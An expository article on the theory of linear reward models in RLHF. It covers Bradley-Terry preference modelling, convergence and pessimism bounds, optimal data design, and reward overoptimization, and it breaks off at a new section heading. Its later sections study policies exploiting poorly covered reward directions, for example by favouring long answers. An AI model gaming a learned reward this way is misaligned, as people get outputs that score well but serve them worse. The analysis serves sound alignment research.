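# Linear Reward Models in the Theory of RLHF: What They Prove and Whether They Are a Limitation

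## Reward models, preference data and what "linear" means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs rather than on an objective written in advance. Developers use it mostly on large language models. People compare answers the model gave to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to assign a single score to any prompt and answer pair. The developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores.

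Much of the mathematical theory of RLHF concerns the reward model. In practice, the reward model is a deep neural network, often with billions of parameters. In most theorems, it is a linear reward model, which is a weighted sum of a fixed list of measurements of the answer, with only the weights learned. How far these results carry over to neural networks depends first on what "linear" means, and the word usually covers several separate assumptions.

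### The pipeline

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides RLHF into three steps: train a language model that can follow instructions, collect preference data and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI used this procedure to build InstructGPT, whose methods ChatGPT largely adopted. About 40 contractors supplied the human data. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstration answers to about 13,000 prompts. For the reward model, the contractors ranked four to nine sampled answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 comparisons. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so reward modelling has to treat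 each comparison as a noisy observation.

The last step treats the language model as a *policy*, a rule π that gives each response y a probability given the prompt x. Reinforcement learning changes the policy so as to solve

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The first term is the average score. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model π_ref, usually the instruction-tuned model from the first step. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and β sets how heavily that difference is penalized. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) gives several reasons for the penalty, including that it keeps the outputs varied and keeps the policy within the range where the learned reward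 is valid. Without the penalty, the policy can learn to produce responses that score well but that people dislike. The resulting fall in true reward is called overoptimization.

Theorists can usually study RLHF as a *contextual bandit*, a simple kind of reinforcement learning problem, because each episode consists of one prompt, one response and one score, with no later consequences.

### The Bradley-Terry model, with one comparison by hand

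To get from comparisons to scores, one needs a model of how people choose. The standard choice dates from 1952 and carries the names of Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Suppose every response i has a hidden strength p_i > 0, and a judge prefers i to j with probability p_i/(p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score, p_i = exp(r_i), gives

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) \;=\; \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}} \;=\; \sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

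Here σ is the logistic function. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares the scheme to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points predicts how often one beats the other. The reward model in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) likewise predicts the log odds that labelers judge one summary better than another.

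Training means choosing the reward function that makes the observed choices most probable, which is called the maximum likelihood estimate (MLE). This is equivalent to minimising the average logistic loss, −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

If a reward model gives response A a score of 1.2 and response B a score of −0.2, the difference is 1.4, and the predicted probability that a labeler picks A is σ(1.4) = 1/(1 + e^(−1.4)) ≈ 0.802. If the labeler picks A, the loss is −log 0.802 ≈ 0.22. If the labeler picks B, the loss is −log 0.198 ≈ 1.62, and training pushes the two scores together much harder than it would have pushed them apart had the labeler picked A.

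Only the difference between the two scores matters, so scores of 101.2 and 99.8 would have given the same prediction and the same loss. Pairwise data identify only reward differences, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) put it in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Since both responses answer the same prompt, any part of the reward that depends only on the prompt also cancels. The comparisons therefore leave a constant in the reward undetermined, which OpenAI set for InstructGPT by shifting the scores so that the labelers' own demonstrations averaged zero.

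The Bradley-Terry model is a separate assumption from linearity. One can use it with any reward function, or use a linear reward without it. Bradley-Terry implies that labelers' error rate approaches zero as the gap in quality grows, but real people still make some mistakes when the gap is large. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the labeler answers at random, which would lower the 80% above to about 77%.

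### Features and weights

A *feature map* φ turns a prompt and response into a vector of d numbers. A *linear reward model* scores the pair by multiplying each number by a weight and adding up:

$$r(x,y) \;=\; \theta\cdot\varphi(x,y) \;=\; \theta_1\varphi_1(x,y)+\dots+\theta_d\varphi_d(x,y).$$

Suppose φ records the share of a response's claims that are correct and its length in hundreds of words. Response A has φ(A) = (0.9, 1.2), and response B has φ(B) = (0.4, 2.0). With weights θ = (2, −0.5), A scores 1.8 − 0.6 = 1.2 and B scores 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2, which are the scores used above. The prediction depends only on θ · (φ(A) − φ(B)), here θ · (0.5, −0.8). As Liu and colleagues note, fitting a linear reward to comparisons is therefore logistic regression on feature differences. Its loss is convex in θ, so any local minimum is also a global minimum.

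The model gave A a probability of 0.80 and the labeler chose A, so the error is 0.20. In a single training step, gradient descent keeps the features fixed and changes the weights θ by the step size times the error times the feature difference. With a step size of 1, the weights go from (2, −0.5) to about (2.10, −0.66), and the predicted probability of A rises from 0.80 to 0.83.

"Linear" describes how the score depends on θ once φ is given, and it puts no restriction on how φ depends on the text. Suppose people prefer answers of 150 words and like them less the further they are from that length in either direction, so that the reward for an answer of ℓ words is −(ℓ − 150)². This expands to −ℓ² + 300ℓ − 22,500, which is linear in the features (ℓ², ℓ) with weights (−1, 300), plus a constant that cancels in every comparison. The true rewards for the simulated robots of Christiano and colleagues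 were quadratic in the features, so they also become linear if φ includes the squares and products of those features. The features don't have to be quantities a person would think of measuring. φ can be the output of a neural network with dozens of nonlinear layers.

Assuming a linear reward without restricting φ rules out no reward function on a finite set of prompt-response pairs, because a single φ makes them all linear. For a set of N pairs, this φ maps each pair to a *one-hot* vector, which has N entries, with a 1 in the pair's own position and 0 everywhere else. If each weight in θ equals the reward of the corresponding pair, then θ · φ(x, y) is exactly the right reward for every pair.

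A one-hot reward model learns nothing about a response that nobody has compared. Each comparison changes only the weights of the two responses shown, and the weight of an unseen response never enters the likelihood. Language has far too many possible responses for this to work. In one set of experiments, Ziegler and colleagues had GPT-2 write continuations of 24 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (words or fragments of words), which allows about 7 × 10^112 possible continuations of a single prompt. They collected 5,000 human judgements, each on four continuations, so labelers saw at most 20,000 continuations. People still preferred the fine-tuned model to the original 86% of the time, which a one-hot reward model could not have achieved. To generalise, a reward model needs features that different responses share, so that a judgement of one response also affects the rewards it assigns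 to others.

At the opposite extreme, d = 1 and the only feature is the true reward itself. This model is also linear and generalises perfectly, but nobody can write the feature down. The real assumptions a linear theory makes about human preferences are therefore its choice of φ and the size of d relative to the amount of data.

A linear reward also gives the optimal policy a simple shape. For any reward r, the policy that solves the penalised problem above is

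$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

because the objective equals a constant minus β times the KL divergence from π to this distribution, and that divergence is smallest, at zero, when the two coincide. Put in r = θ · φ, and let the reference model either treat all responses alike or have the exponential form itself. The result is a *log-linear policy*, one that gives a response probability proportional to the exponential of a linear function of features. If A and B were the only two responses and the reference model gave them equal odds, the policy would choose A with probability σ(1.4/β). That is 80% at β = 1, the labelers' own rate, and 94% at β = 0.5.

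### Four assumptions under one name

When a theorem begins "assume the reward is linear", it usually assumes four things.

1. Linear form: the reward has the shape θ · φ(x, y).
2. Known and fixed features: the learner has φ before seeing any comparison, and reward training does not change it.
3. Realizability: the true reward belongs to the class of functions that the learner searches. For a linear class, some θ* reproduces the true reward exactly.
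4. Bounded features and weights: no feature vector is longer than some L, and no weight vector longer than some B.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, who prove how quickly the MLE approaches θ*, pack all four into one numbered assumption. They add the condition that the weights sum to zero. (With one-hot features that condition removes the free constant, since adding the same amount to every weight shifts every reward equally.)

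Each of the four conditions can fail while the others hold. The one-hot construction satisfies the linear form, fixed features and realizability, but it allows no generalization beyond the data. Realizability can also be assumed without linearity. A theorist can assume that the true reward is some neural network in a given family, and many who drop linearity make a similar assumption.

Realizability can also fail when the features are known and fixed. This is called *misspecification*. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022), a robotics thesis, gives an example in which a robot plays a variant of mini-golf. Users give eight targets scores from 2 to 9, and the robot learns their taste by asking which of two shots they prefer. Under the linear reward, the best shot always lies near a corner of the region the robot can reach, whatever the weights. If a user's favourite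 target lies elsewhere, no θ can express that user's reward, and asking more questions will not help. After 15 questions, a Gaussian process, a more flexible model that does not require the reward to be a weighted sum, predicted users' choices significantly better than the linear model.

The bounds on features and weights matter for two reasons. First, they keep comparisons informative about the size of a reward difference. If features and weights have length at most 1, two rewards differ by at most 2, and each outcome of a comparison has a probability between 12% and 88%. If the difference were 10, only about one judgement in 22,000 would favour the lower-reward response. Comparisons would then hardly distinguish a gap of 10 from a gap of 12, and any estimate of the gap would be very imprecise. Second, if some weight vector predicts every comparison in the data correctly, as happens with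 the single comparison worked out above, each doubling of that vector raises the likelihood, so the MLE does not exist without a limit on θ.

### From linear utility to neural rewards

The weighted sum is much older than RLHF. The economist Daniel McFadden published the conditional logit model in 1974. In this model, a traveller choosing between a car and a bus gets a utility from each that is a weighted sum of attributes such as cost and travel time. The traveller chooses an option with probability proportional to the exponential of its utility. With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry model with a linear reward. Roboticists use the same choice rule, which Bıyık identifies as the multinomial logit model.

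Linear rewards came into machine learning largely through *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward function from demonstrations of good behaviour. Bıyık lists apprenticeship learning and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning among the methods that assume the reward is a linear combination of features, and follows earlier work in treating the features as known. This is quite natural for a driving task, where an engineer can name the things that matter (keeping to the lane, speed, distance from other cars) but doesn't know how a given person weighs them. Computation was another motive, because Bıyık's methods keep a probability distribution over the weights, which becomes difficult in practice when there are many parameters.

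Early work on learning from comparisons also used linear rewards. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng et al., 2023) traces RLHF to preference-based reinforcement learning, which Akrour et al. and Cheng et al. introduced independently in 2011. In follow-up papers from 2012 and 2014, Akrour et al. could assume a reward linear in hand-coded features because their tasks were small, either discrete or continuous with four degrees of freedom.

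In 2017, Christiano and colleagues kept the basic approach but replaced the weighted sum of hand-coded features with a deep network. They wanted to train simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and agents that played Atari games from the screen, and nobody had a list of relevant measurements for these tasks. People compared video clips one or two seconds long, and feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions was enough to solve complex tasks. The team reported that the nonlinear reward models also required changes to the training procedure, including averaging an ensemble of reward networks. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language models.

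Most theorists did not follow. In a 2023 survey of the field, Zhu and colleagues found that most theory on ranking dealt with the *tabular* case, in which each item has an unrelated reward (the one-hot model). Theory on reinforcement learning from comparisons had only recently extended from the tabular case to linear and more general functions. Empirical researchers mostly fitted neural networks. In 2026, Liu and colleagues still used the linear model to illustrate reward learning for statisticians.

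### How a language-model reward model is built

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model. The last layer of a language model, called the "unembedding" layer, turns its final internal vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Developers replace this layer with a *reward head*, a linear layer with a single output. The rest of the original network is called the *backbone*.

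To score a response, the backbone reads the prompt and response together and produces a vector for each token. The reward head uses only the vector at the last real token, often a special marker for the end of the text, because in a left-to-right model only that position has access to the whole text. It multiplies each entry of the vector by a weight and adds the results to get the reward. Lambert calls this the most common implementation. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a method for skipping the separate reward model, and *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describe the usual design in the same way.

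The head is a tiny part of the network. Ziegler and colleagues used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters and a final vector of 1,280 numbers, so the head had about one weight for every 600,000 parameters in the network. They started the head from random values and the backbone from weights already trained to predict text. The vector is longer in newer models. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 numbers for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for the largest GPT-3.

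Training normally changes both the backbone and the linear head. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, write the standard reward as the product of a backbone vector and a linear head, and state that fine-tuning on preference data adjusts the two together. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) likewise treats the parameters of both the head and the embedding as learnable. In the worked example, the error of 0.20 changed only the weights (2, −0.5). When the backbone is trained too, which is called *feature learning*, the same error also changes the features, so (0.9, 1.2) and (0.4, 2.0) would be different the next time they were computed.

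Zhu and colleagues have the same architecture in mind. They say a known φ might come from removing the last layer of the pre-trained model and using what is left. They add in a footnote that φ can be trained further during reward learning in InstructGPT, but that they hold it fixed "for simplicity of theoretical analysis".

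## What linear theory proves about learning from comparisons

Zhu and colleagues proved that, with linear rewards and enough comparisons, the MLE predicts the reward gaps between the compared responses to any desired accuracy. They also proved that a policy that picks the response with the highest estimated reward can still do badly, and that more data of the same kind need not help. The policy can fail because comparisons provide information only about the feature directions in which the compared responses differ.

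The setting is simpler than real RLHF. Prompts come from a fixed distribution, people compare n pairs of responses, and no more data are collected. The final policy is *greedy*, meaning it always gives the response with the highest estimated reward, without a KL penalty. Its *suboptimality* is the average true reward of the best policy minus its own.

### How fast the estimate converges

For comparison i, let z_i be the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one. The MLE θ̂ minimises the average of −log σ(θ · z_i) over all weight vectors of length at most B. Its accuracy depends on the covariance matrix of the feature differences,

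$$\Sigma=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n z_i z_i^\top, \qquad \|v\|_\Sigma^2 = v^\top\Sigma v=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (v\cdot z_i)^2 .$$

If v is the estimation error θ̂ − θ*, then v · z_i is the error in the estimated reward gap for comparison i, and ‖v‖_Σ is the root-mean-square of those errors. If no compared pair differs along some direction, error in that direction does not change this norm.

The central lemma holds for any λ > 0. With probability at least 1 − δ,

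$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\Sigma+\lambda I}\;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}+\lambda B^2},\qquad \gamma=\frac{1}{2+e^{2LB}+e^{-2LB}} .$$

C is a universal constant, L is the largest length of a feature vector, and λ is a small number that keeps the matrix invertible when some direction has no data. With λ near zero, the error is of order √(d/n).

The proof compares the curvature of the loss with the noise in its slope. The second derivative of the loss is an average of the matrices z_i z_iᵀ, each multiplied by p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the observed choice. Two rewards differ by at most 2LB, so p(1 − p) is at least γ, and the second derivative is at least γΣ. At the true weights θ*, the slope consists only of label noise, an average of independent errors with mean zero, and its size is about √(d/n) in the units set by Σ. Since θ̂ has a loss no higher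 than θ* does, the distance between them is at most about the noise divided by the curvature, or √(d/n)/γ.

### The bound at the scale of a language model

If the final vector has d = 4,096 numbers, as in LLaMA 7B, and there are n = 100,000 comparisons, then √(d/n) ≈ 0.20, and log(1/δ) is negligible next to d. An error of 0.20 in a typical reward gap would be quite good, since it changes a predicted probability by at most five percentage points.

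The factor 1/γ matters because it grows roughly like e^(2LB), the exponential of the largest reward gap the assumptions allow. In the main text, Zhu and colleagues print γ with LB in the exponents, but their proof gives 2LB, because the difference of two feature vectors can be twice as long as either. The table sets C = 1.

| Largest reward gap, 2LB | Chance that the better response wins at that gap | 1/γ | Bound on the error | Largest error possible at all |
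|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 5.1 | 1.0 | 2 |
| 2 | 88% | 9.5 | 1.9 | 4 |
| 4 | 98% | 57 | 11 | 8 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 405 | 82 | 12 |

Once the assumptions allow pairs on which people agree 98% of the time, the bound exceeds any error that two weight vectors of length B could produce. Bringing it back to 0.20 would take about 320 million comparisons. The true error is probably much smaller, because γ is the curvature of the most lopsided comparison possible and the proof applies it to every comparison. Evenly matched pairs have p(1 − p) = 1/4, which would make the factor 4. The lemma is a good guide to how error scales with d and n, but it doesn't guarantee that a reward head of this size is accurate.

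### Rankings split into pairs

For InstructGPT, OpenAI split each ranking of four to nine responses into pairs. The usual model of a full ranking is Plackett-Luce, in which the labeler chooses a response as the best with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, then chooses among the rest in the same way, and so on. Each pair in such a ranking follows the Bradley-Terry model, but the pairs depend on one another, because if A beats B and B beats C, then A must also beat C.

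Zhu and colleagues prove that an estimate which ignores this dependence still converges to θ* at the √(d/n) rate, with n now counting rankings. It does waste some information, because the MLE for whole rankings has a smaller variance in large samples. (Their finite-sample bound for whole rankings is actually worse, by a factor of K², which they put down to a loose analysis.)

Splitting the rankings wastes a modest amount of data. If all K responses are equally good, the split estimate is 94% efficient for K = 4 and 88% efficient for K = 9, according to the two variance formulas. At K = 9, OpenAI would have needed about 14% more rankings to make up the difference. In simulations with three random features, Zhu and colleagues also found a larger gap at K = 9 than at K = 4.

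### A weight that the comparisons leave open

Return to the reward with two features, the share of correct claims and the length in hundreds of words, and with true weights (2, −0.5). Suppose people only ever compare answers of 120 words. Every feature difference then has a zero in its second entry, and

$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}s&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},$$

where s is the average squared difference in correctness. The weight on length cancels in every comparison, so (2, 0.5) fits any such dataset exactly as well as (2, −0.5). A million more comparisons would sharpen the first weight and leave the second wherever training happened to put it. The lemma remains true, because ‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ ignores the second weight. A positive λ doesn't help either, since it only restates the limit on the length of θ.

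The damage appears when the policy can write longer answers. With weights (2, 0.5), a 400-word answer that is 70% correct gets an estimated reward of 3.4, and a 120-word answer that is 90% correct gets 2.4. The greedy policy therefore picks the long answer, even though its true reward is −0.6 and the short answer's is 1.2.

### A greedy policy that fails at every sample size

Zhu and colleagues show that a single comparison in the neglected direction does not fix this. Their example is a prompt with four possible responses and true weights θ* = (−1, 0.1, 0.9). The third feature is zero for every response and is there only so that the weights can sum to zero. Of the n comparisons, n − 1 are between a₁ and a₂, and one is between a₂ and a₃. None includes a₄, the best response.

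| Response | Features | True reward | Estimated reward if a₂ beats a₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.46 |
| a₂ | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 |
| a₃ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| a₄ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.10 |

Responses a₁ and a₂ differ only in the second feature, so the comparisons between them determine the second weight, which is close to 0.1 when n is large. That is enough to place a₄ slightly above a₃. The first weight depends entirely on the single comparison of a₂ with a₃, which the worse response, a₂, wins with probability σ(−1) ≈ 0.27. When a₂ wins, the likelihood increases with the first weight, so only the limit B = 2 on the length of θ keeps that weight finite, at about 1.36. The last column of the table shows this case, in which the greedy policy picks a₁ and loses 1.0 in true reward.

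For n above 500, the proof shows that the second weight stays small enough for this argument with probability at least one half. The expected suboptimality is therefore at least 0.26 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.13, and the theorem gives a lower bound of 0.1 for every n > 1. As n grows, the actual expected loss settles near 0.27, which is the probability of the upset times the loss of 1.0. The error in the Σ norm still goes to zero, because the badly estimated weight affects one comparison out of n. At n = 10,000, the error in the first weight is about 2.4 but contributes 0.024 to the root-mean-square error.

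### Pessimism

Their remedy is *pessimism*, which means judging a policy by the lowest value consistent with the data. The lemma defines an ellipsoid of weight vectors around θ̂ that contains θ* with probability at least 1 − δ. The learner gives each policy the lowest average reward that any weight vector in the ellipsoid assigns to it. If one ignores the separate limit on the length of θ, this minimum has a closed form,

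$$\hat J(\pi)=\hat\theta\cdot(\bar\varphi_\pi-v)\;-\;f\,\|\bar\varphi_\pi-v\|_{(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}} .$$

Here φ̄_π is the average feature vector of the policy's responses, f is the right-hand side of the lemma, and v is a baseline that the learner chooses. The second term is a penalty that grows when the policy's features point in directions that few comparisons cover.

The baseline v is needed because comparisons provide information only about differences between responses. If two responses have features (1, 1) and (1, 0), the first entry is the same in both, so without a baseline the penalty for either response grows without limit as λ goes to zero. With v = (1, 0), the penalty norm for (1, 1) is at most 1. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as v.

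The suboptimality of the pessimistic policy is then at most

$$C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}+\lambda B^2}\;\cdot\;\|\bar\varphi_{\pi^*}-v\|_{(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}} .$$

The bound depends only on how well the data cover the best policy π*. If θ* lies in the ellipsoid, the pessimistic value of any policy is no higher than its true value. The learner chose the policy with the highest pessimistic value, so the true value of that policy is at least the pessimistic value of π*, which is below the true value of π* by at most twice its penalty. A similar argument for the greedy policy also requires good coverage of whatever response that policy chooses, and whoever collects the data can't know in advance which response that will be.

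In the four-response example, the penalties for a₁ and a₂ stay about constant as n grows, because more comparisons of a₁ with a₂ give no information about the first weight. The penalty for a₄ shrinks like 1/√n, and a₃ has no penalty. The pessimistic learner therefore rules out a₁ and a₂ and chooses between a₃ and a₄, so its suboptimality is at most 0.1. But the constants are again very large. With the theorem's values, C = 1 and δ = 0.05, the learner needs about 50 million comparisons before it prefers a₄ to a₃. Zhu and colleagues simulated this example with 10 to 500 comparisons and 100 repetitions at each size. Suboptimality shrank towards zero for the pessimistic policy but not for the greedy one.

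No method can improve on the rate in the worst case. For d > 6 and enough data, Zhu and colleagues construct problems with a coverage term of at most Λ on which every algorithm's worst-case suboptimality is at least a constant times Λ√(d/n). These problems have bounded weights and features, so they don't settle whether a factor as large as e^(2LB) is necessary.

### When the plain estimate is enough

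The counterexample is unusual in that it compares a₂ with a₃ only once, however large n becomes. If this pair made up 1% of 10,000 comparisons, a₂ would have less than a one in 100,000 chance of winning at least half of them, and the greedy policy would almost certainly avoid a₁ and a₂.

Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, proves a general version. When people compare responses sampled from the reference policy, the expected loss from picking the response with the highest estimated reward falls exponentially in the number of comparisons, without pessimism. The proof assumes realizability and a minimum reward gap between the best and second-best responses under every reward function the learner considers. The linear class of Zhu and colleagues does not meet this condition, because it contains θ = 0, under which all responses tie. The exponential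 rate also includes a constant that comes from a compactness argument, so the theorem can't be used to calculate how many comparisons a particular model needs. The constant could be tiny for a language model, because its reference policy may almost never produce the best response.

A KL penalty also avoids this problem. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, keep the plain MLE but use it in the penalised objective, as practitioners do. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the resulting policy keeps the probability of every response within a factor of e^(1/β) of its reference probability, so it never puts all its weight on one poorly covered response. To come within ε of the best penalised value, the method needs comparisons proportional to 1/ε, while unpenalised problems generally need 1/ε². The theorem requires realizability but not linearity.

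This doesn't contradict the counterexample either, because the number of comparisons needed is also proportional to a coverage coefficient, the largest ratio between how often the reference policy would produce a pair and how often that pair appears in the data. In the counterexample a₄ never appears in the data, so the coefficient is infinite if the reference policy ever produces a₄. The guarantee also weakens quickly as β falls and optimisation gets stronger, with its leading factor rising from about 120 at β = 1 to about 1.8 million at β = 0.2.

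### Where linearity does the work

For a general reward function, the second derivative of the loss has two parts. One is the average of p(1 − p) times the outer product of the gradient of the reward gap with itself, which is positive semidefinite. The other contains the second derivative of the reward gap with respect to the parameters θ and can have either sign. For a linear reward, that second derivative is zero, so only the first part remains and the loss is convex.

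The gradient of a linear reward is φ(x, y) for every θ. One d × d matrix therefore summarises which directions n comparisons cover, and it doesn't depend on the current estimate or on which responses won. The norm in the penalty uses the same matrix to measure the uncertainty about any response, including unseen ones. In a neural network, both the gradient and the curvature change as the parameters change. Zhu and colleagues note that their algorithm may not be directly implementable for neural networks, and in their appendix they prove only a weaker bound for smooth nonlinear rewards.

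Since Σ does not depend on the labels, a developer can compute it before paying anyone to label. Zhu and colleagues suggest comparing the pair whose feature difference has the largest uncertainty given the pairs chosen so far. In *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024) turn this into a procedure for choosing the whole dataset at once. They start from a large pool of prompts, each with several responses, and embed every response with a known feature map. They then look for the mix of pairs that minimises the largest uncertainty over all possible pairs, a classical problem in experimental design. A standard optimisation method (the Frank-Wolfe algorithm) solves it approximately, and labelers see only the T selected pairs.

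In the four-response example, the optimal design spends half the comparisons on a₁ against a₃ and half on a₂ against a₄. Ignoring the third entry, the feature differences are (1, 1) and (1, −1), which together cover both directions equally. The design never compares a₁ with a₂, the pair that took up nearly all the data in the counterexample. The most informative pairs need not contain the best responses. Comparing two excellent responses with nearly the same features gives little information about θ.

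With this design, Scheid and colleagues bound the loss on the worst prompt in the pool by about 30d/√T, up to a logarithmic factor. They also prove that for some pools no method can do better than e⁻⁵d/(4√T). The two bounds depend on d and T in the same way, but their constants differ by a factor of about 18,000. The rate is d/√T rather than √(d/T) because the guarantee covers every prompt in the pool, whereas the Σ norm averages over comparisons. The difference is large for a reward head with 4,096 inputs. The theorem applies only when T is at least d², or about 16.8 million comparisons. At that point d/√T is still 1, while two rewards can differ by at most 2.

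The design also requires the whole pool in advance. Scheid and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee a loss that shrinks with T if prompts arrive one at a time and an adversary picks the possible responses. For example, the adversary could offer responses that differ in one direction until the last prompt, then responses that differ in another. The learner would have only one comparison in the new direction, as in the counterexample.

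### A bound that starts from known rewards

Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, criticise earlier theory for requiring more coverage than high-dimensional features usually have, and for treating policy training as an exact calculation. They study the policy directly, using a linear reward and a policy of the matching log-linear form, trained to maximise the penalised reward on n prompts. They assume the true rewards are available, so their result does not involve human comparisons.

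The proof uses *algorithmic stability*. If replacing one training prompt barely changes how well the trained policy does on any prompt, then its performance on the training prompts is a good estimate of its performance on new ones. To establish stability, the proof assumes *feature coverage*, which means that any feature vector lies in the space spanned by the feature variation the policy encounters on the training prompts, apart from a remainder that shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. The suboptimality is then of order n^(−1/2), up to logarithmic factors.

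Li and colleagues call this bound dimension-free because d does not appear in it. But the bound still depends on dimension through a constant that contains the inverse of the smallest positive eigenvalue of the covariance matrix. When feature vectors have bounded length, the eigenvalues have a bounded sum, so if the covered space has k dimensions, the smallest positive eigenvalue is at most a constant divided by k. The bound therefore grows at least like √(k/n), which is a real improvement if responses vary in far fewer than 4,096 directions but not if they vary in all of them.

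Li and colleagues also find that plain gradient ascent needs about n² steps to reach the same order of error, and that the stochastic version, which uses one prompt per step, needs about n⁴. For 10,000 prompts, that is about 10⁸ and 10¹⁶ steps. Their simulations, in 24 and 32 dimensions, agree with the n^(−1/2) rate.

Li and colleagues' result complements the theorems on comparisons. It bounds the error from training on a limited set of prompts, assuming the reward is perfect, whereas Zhu and colleagues assume perfect optimisation and bound the error from learning the reward from noisy choices.

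### How much of overoptimization this explains

Zhu and colleagues connect their counterexample to an experiment on overoptimization. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) wanted to measure how true reward changes as a policy is optimised against a learned reward. This would take a huge number of human labels, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those comparisons. They then optimised against the proxies, either by reinforcement learning or by *best-of-n* sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

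The gold reward first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. With s for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold reward followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=s\,(a-b\,s),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=s\,(a-b\log s),$$

where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so they lost less reward to overoptimization. More data helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train no separate reward model, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold reward.

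In both the four-response counterexample and these results, one cause is that the policy favors responses the reward model has little data on. But the counterexample depends on an unlucky label, and Gao and colleagues had none because the response with the higher gold score always won. With such labels, the greedy policy in the counterexample would have picked a₄. The counterexample also lacks the initial rise in true reward. If a policy starts with equal probabilities on the four responses and a₂ has won its comparison, the true reward falls from the first step.

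Estimation error in a linear model often can't produce the rise and fall. Suppose the features of the reference policy's responses are normally distributed. Optimising against θ̂ then shifts their mean in a fixed direction, and the true reward changes linearly with s. A worse estimate can make the line flatter or slope downward, but it can't create a peak. Gao and colleagues similarly find that if the proxy were the gold reward plus independent noise, and both were normal, the gold reward would always rise with the proxy score. They attribute the fall mainly to responses outside the range of the training data, and give the example of a proxy that has learned to favour long answers.

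The example with the unidentified weight on length does reproduce the curve, without any wrong labels. Suppose that with probability 89.9% the reference policy writes a 120-word answer that is 40% correct, with probability 10% one that is also 120 words but 90% correct, and with probability 0.1% the 400-word answer. The learned weights are (2, 0.5), as before. The average true reward starts at 0.30. As β falls, the policy first shifts to the better short answer, and the true reward peaks at about 0.71 near β = 1/3. The policy then shifts to the long answer, and the true reward drops to −0.24 at β = 1/6 and approaches −0.6 as β falls further. The estimated reward rises throughout. Poor coverage can therefore cause overoptimization even when the true reward is exactly linear.

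It probably isn't the whole explanation for what Gao and colleagues saw. With the data held constant at 90,000 comparisons, larger proxies still did better. In the linear bounds, a larger d only increases the error, because the features are correct from the start and a bigger model can't improve them. The proxies were also smaller than the gold model, so they may have been unable to represent its reward.

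Zhu and colleagues see their analysis as a theoretical reason to use a KL penalty, but Gao and colleagues found in their experiment that the penalty did not raise the gold reward at any given KL divergence. It acted like stopping training early, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. The same happens in the length example, where a penalty of β = 1/3 stops the policy near the peak. The developer has to know where the peak is to choose that β, and the penalty applies equally to moves towards better short answers and moves towards long ones. The pessimistic penalty would instead single out the long answer, because Σ is zero in the direction of length.

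## Whether a deep reward model is linear in its last layer

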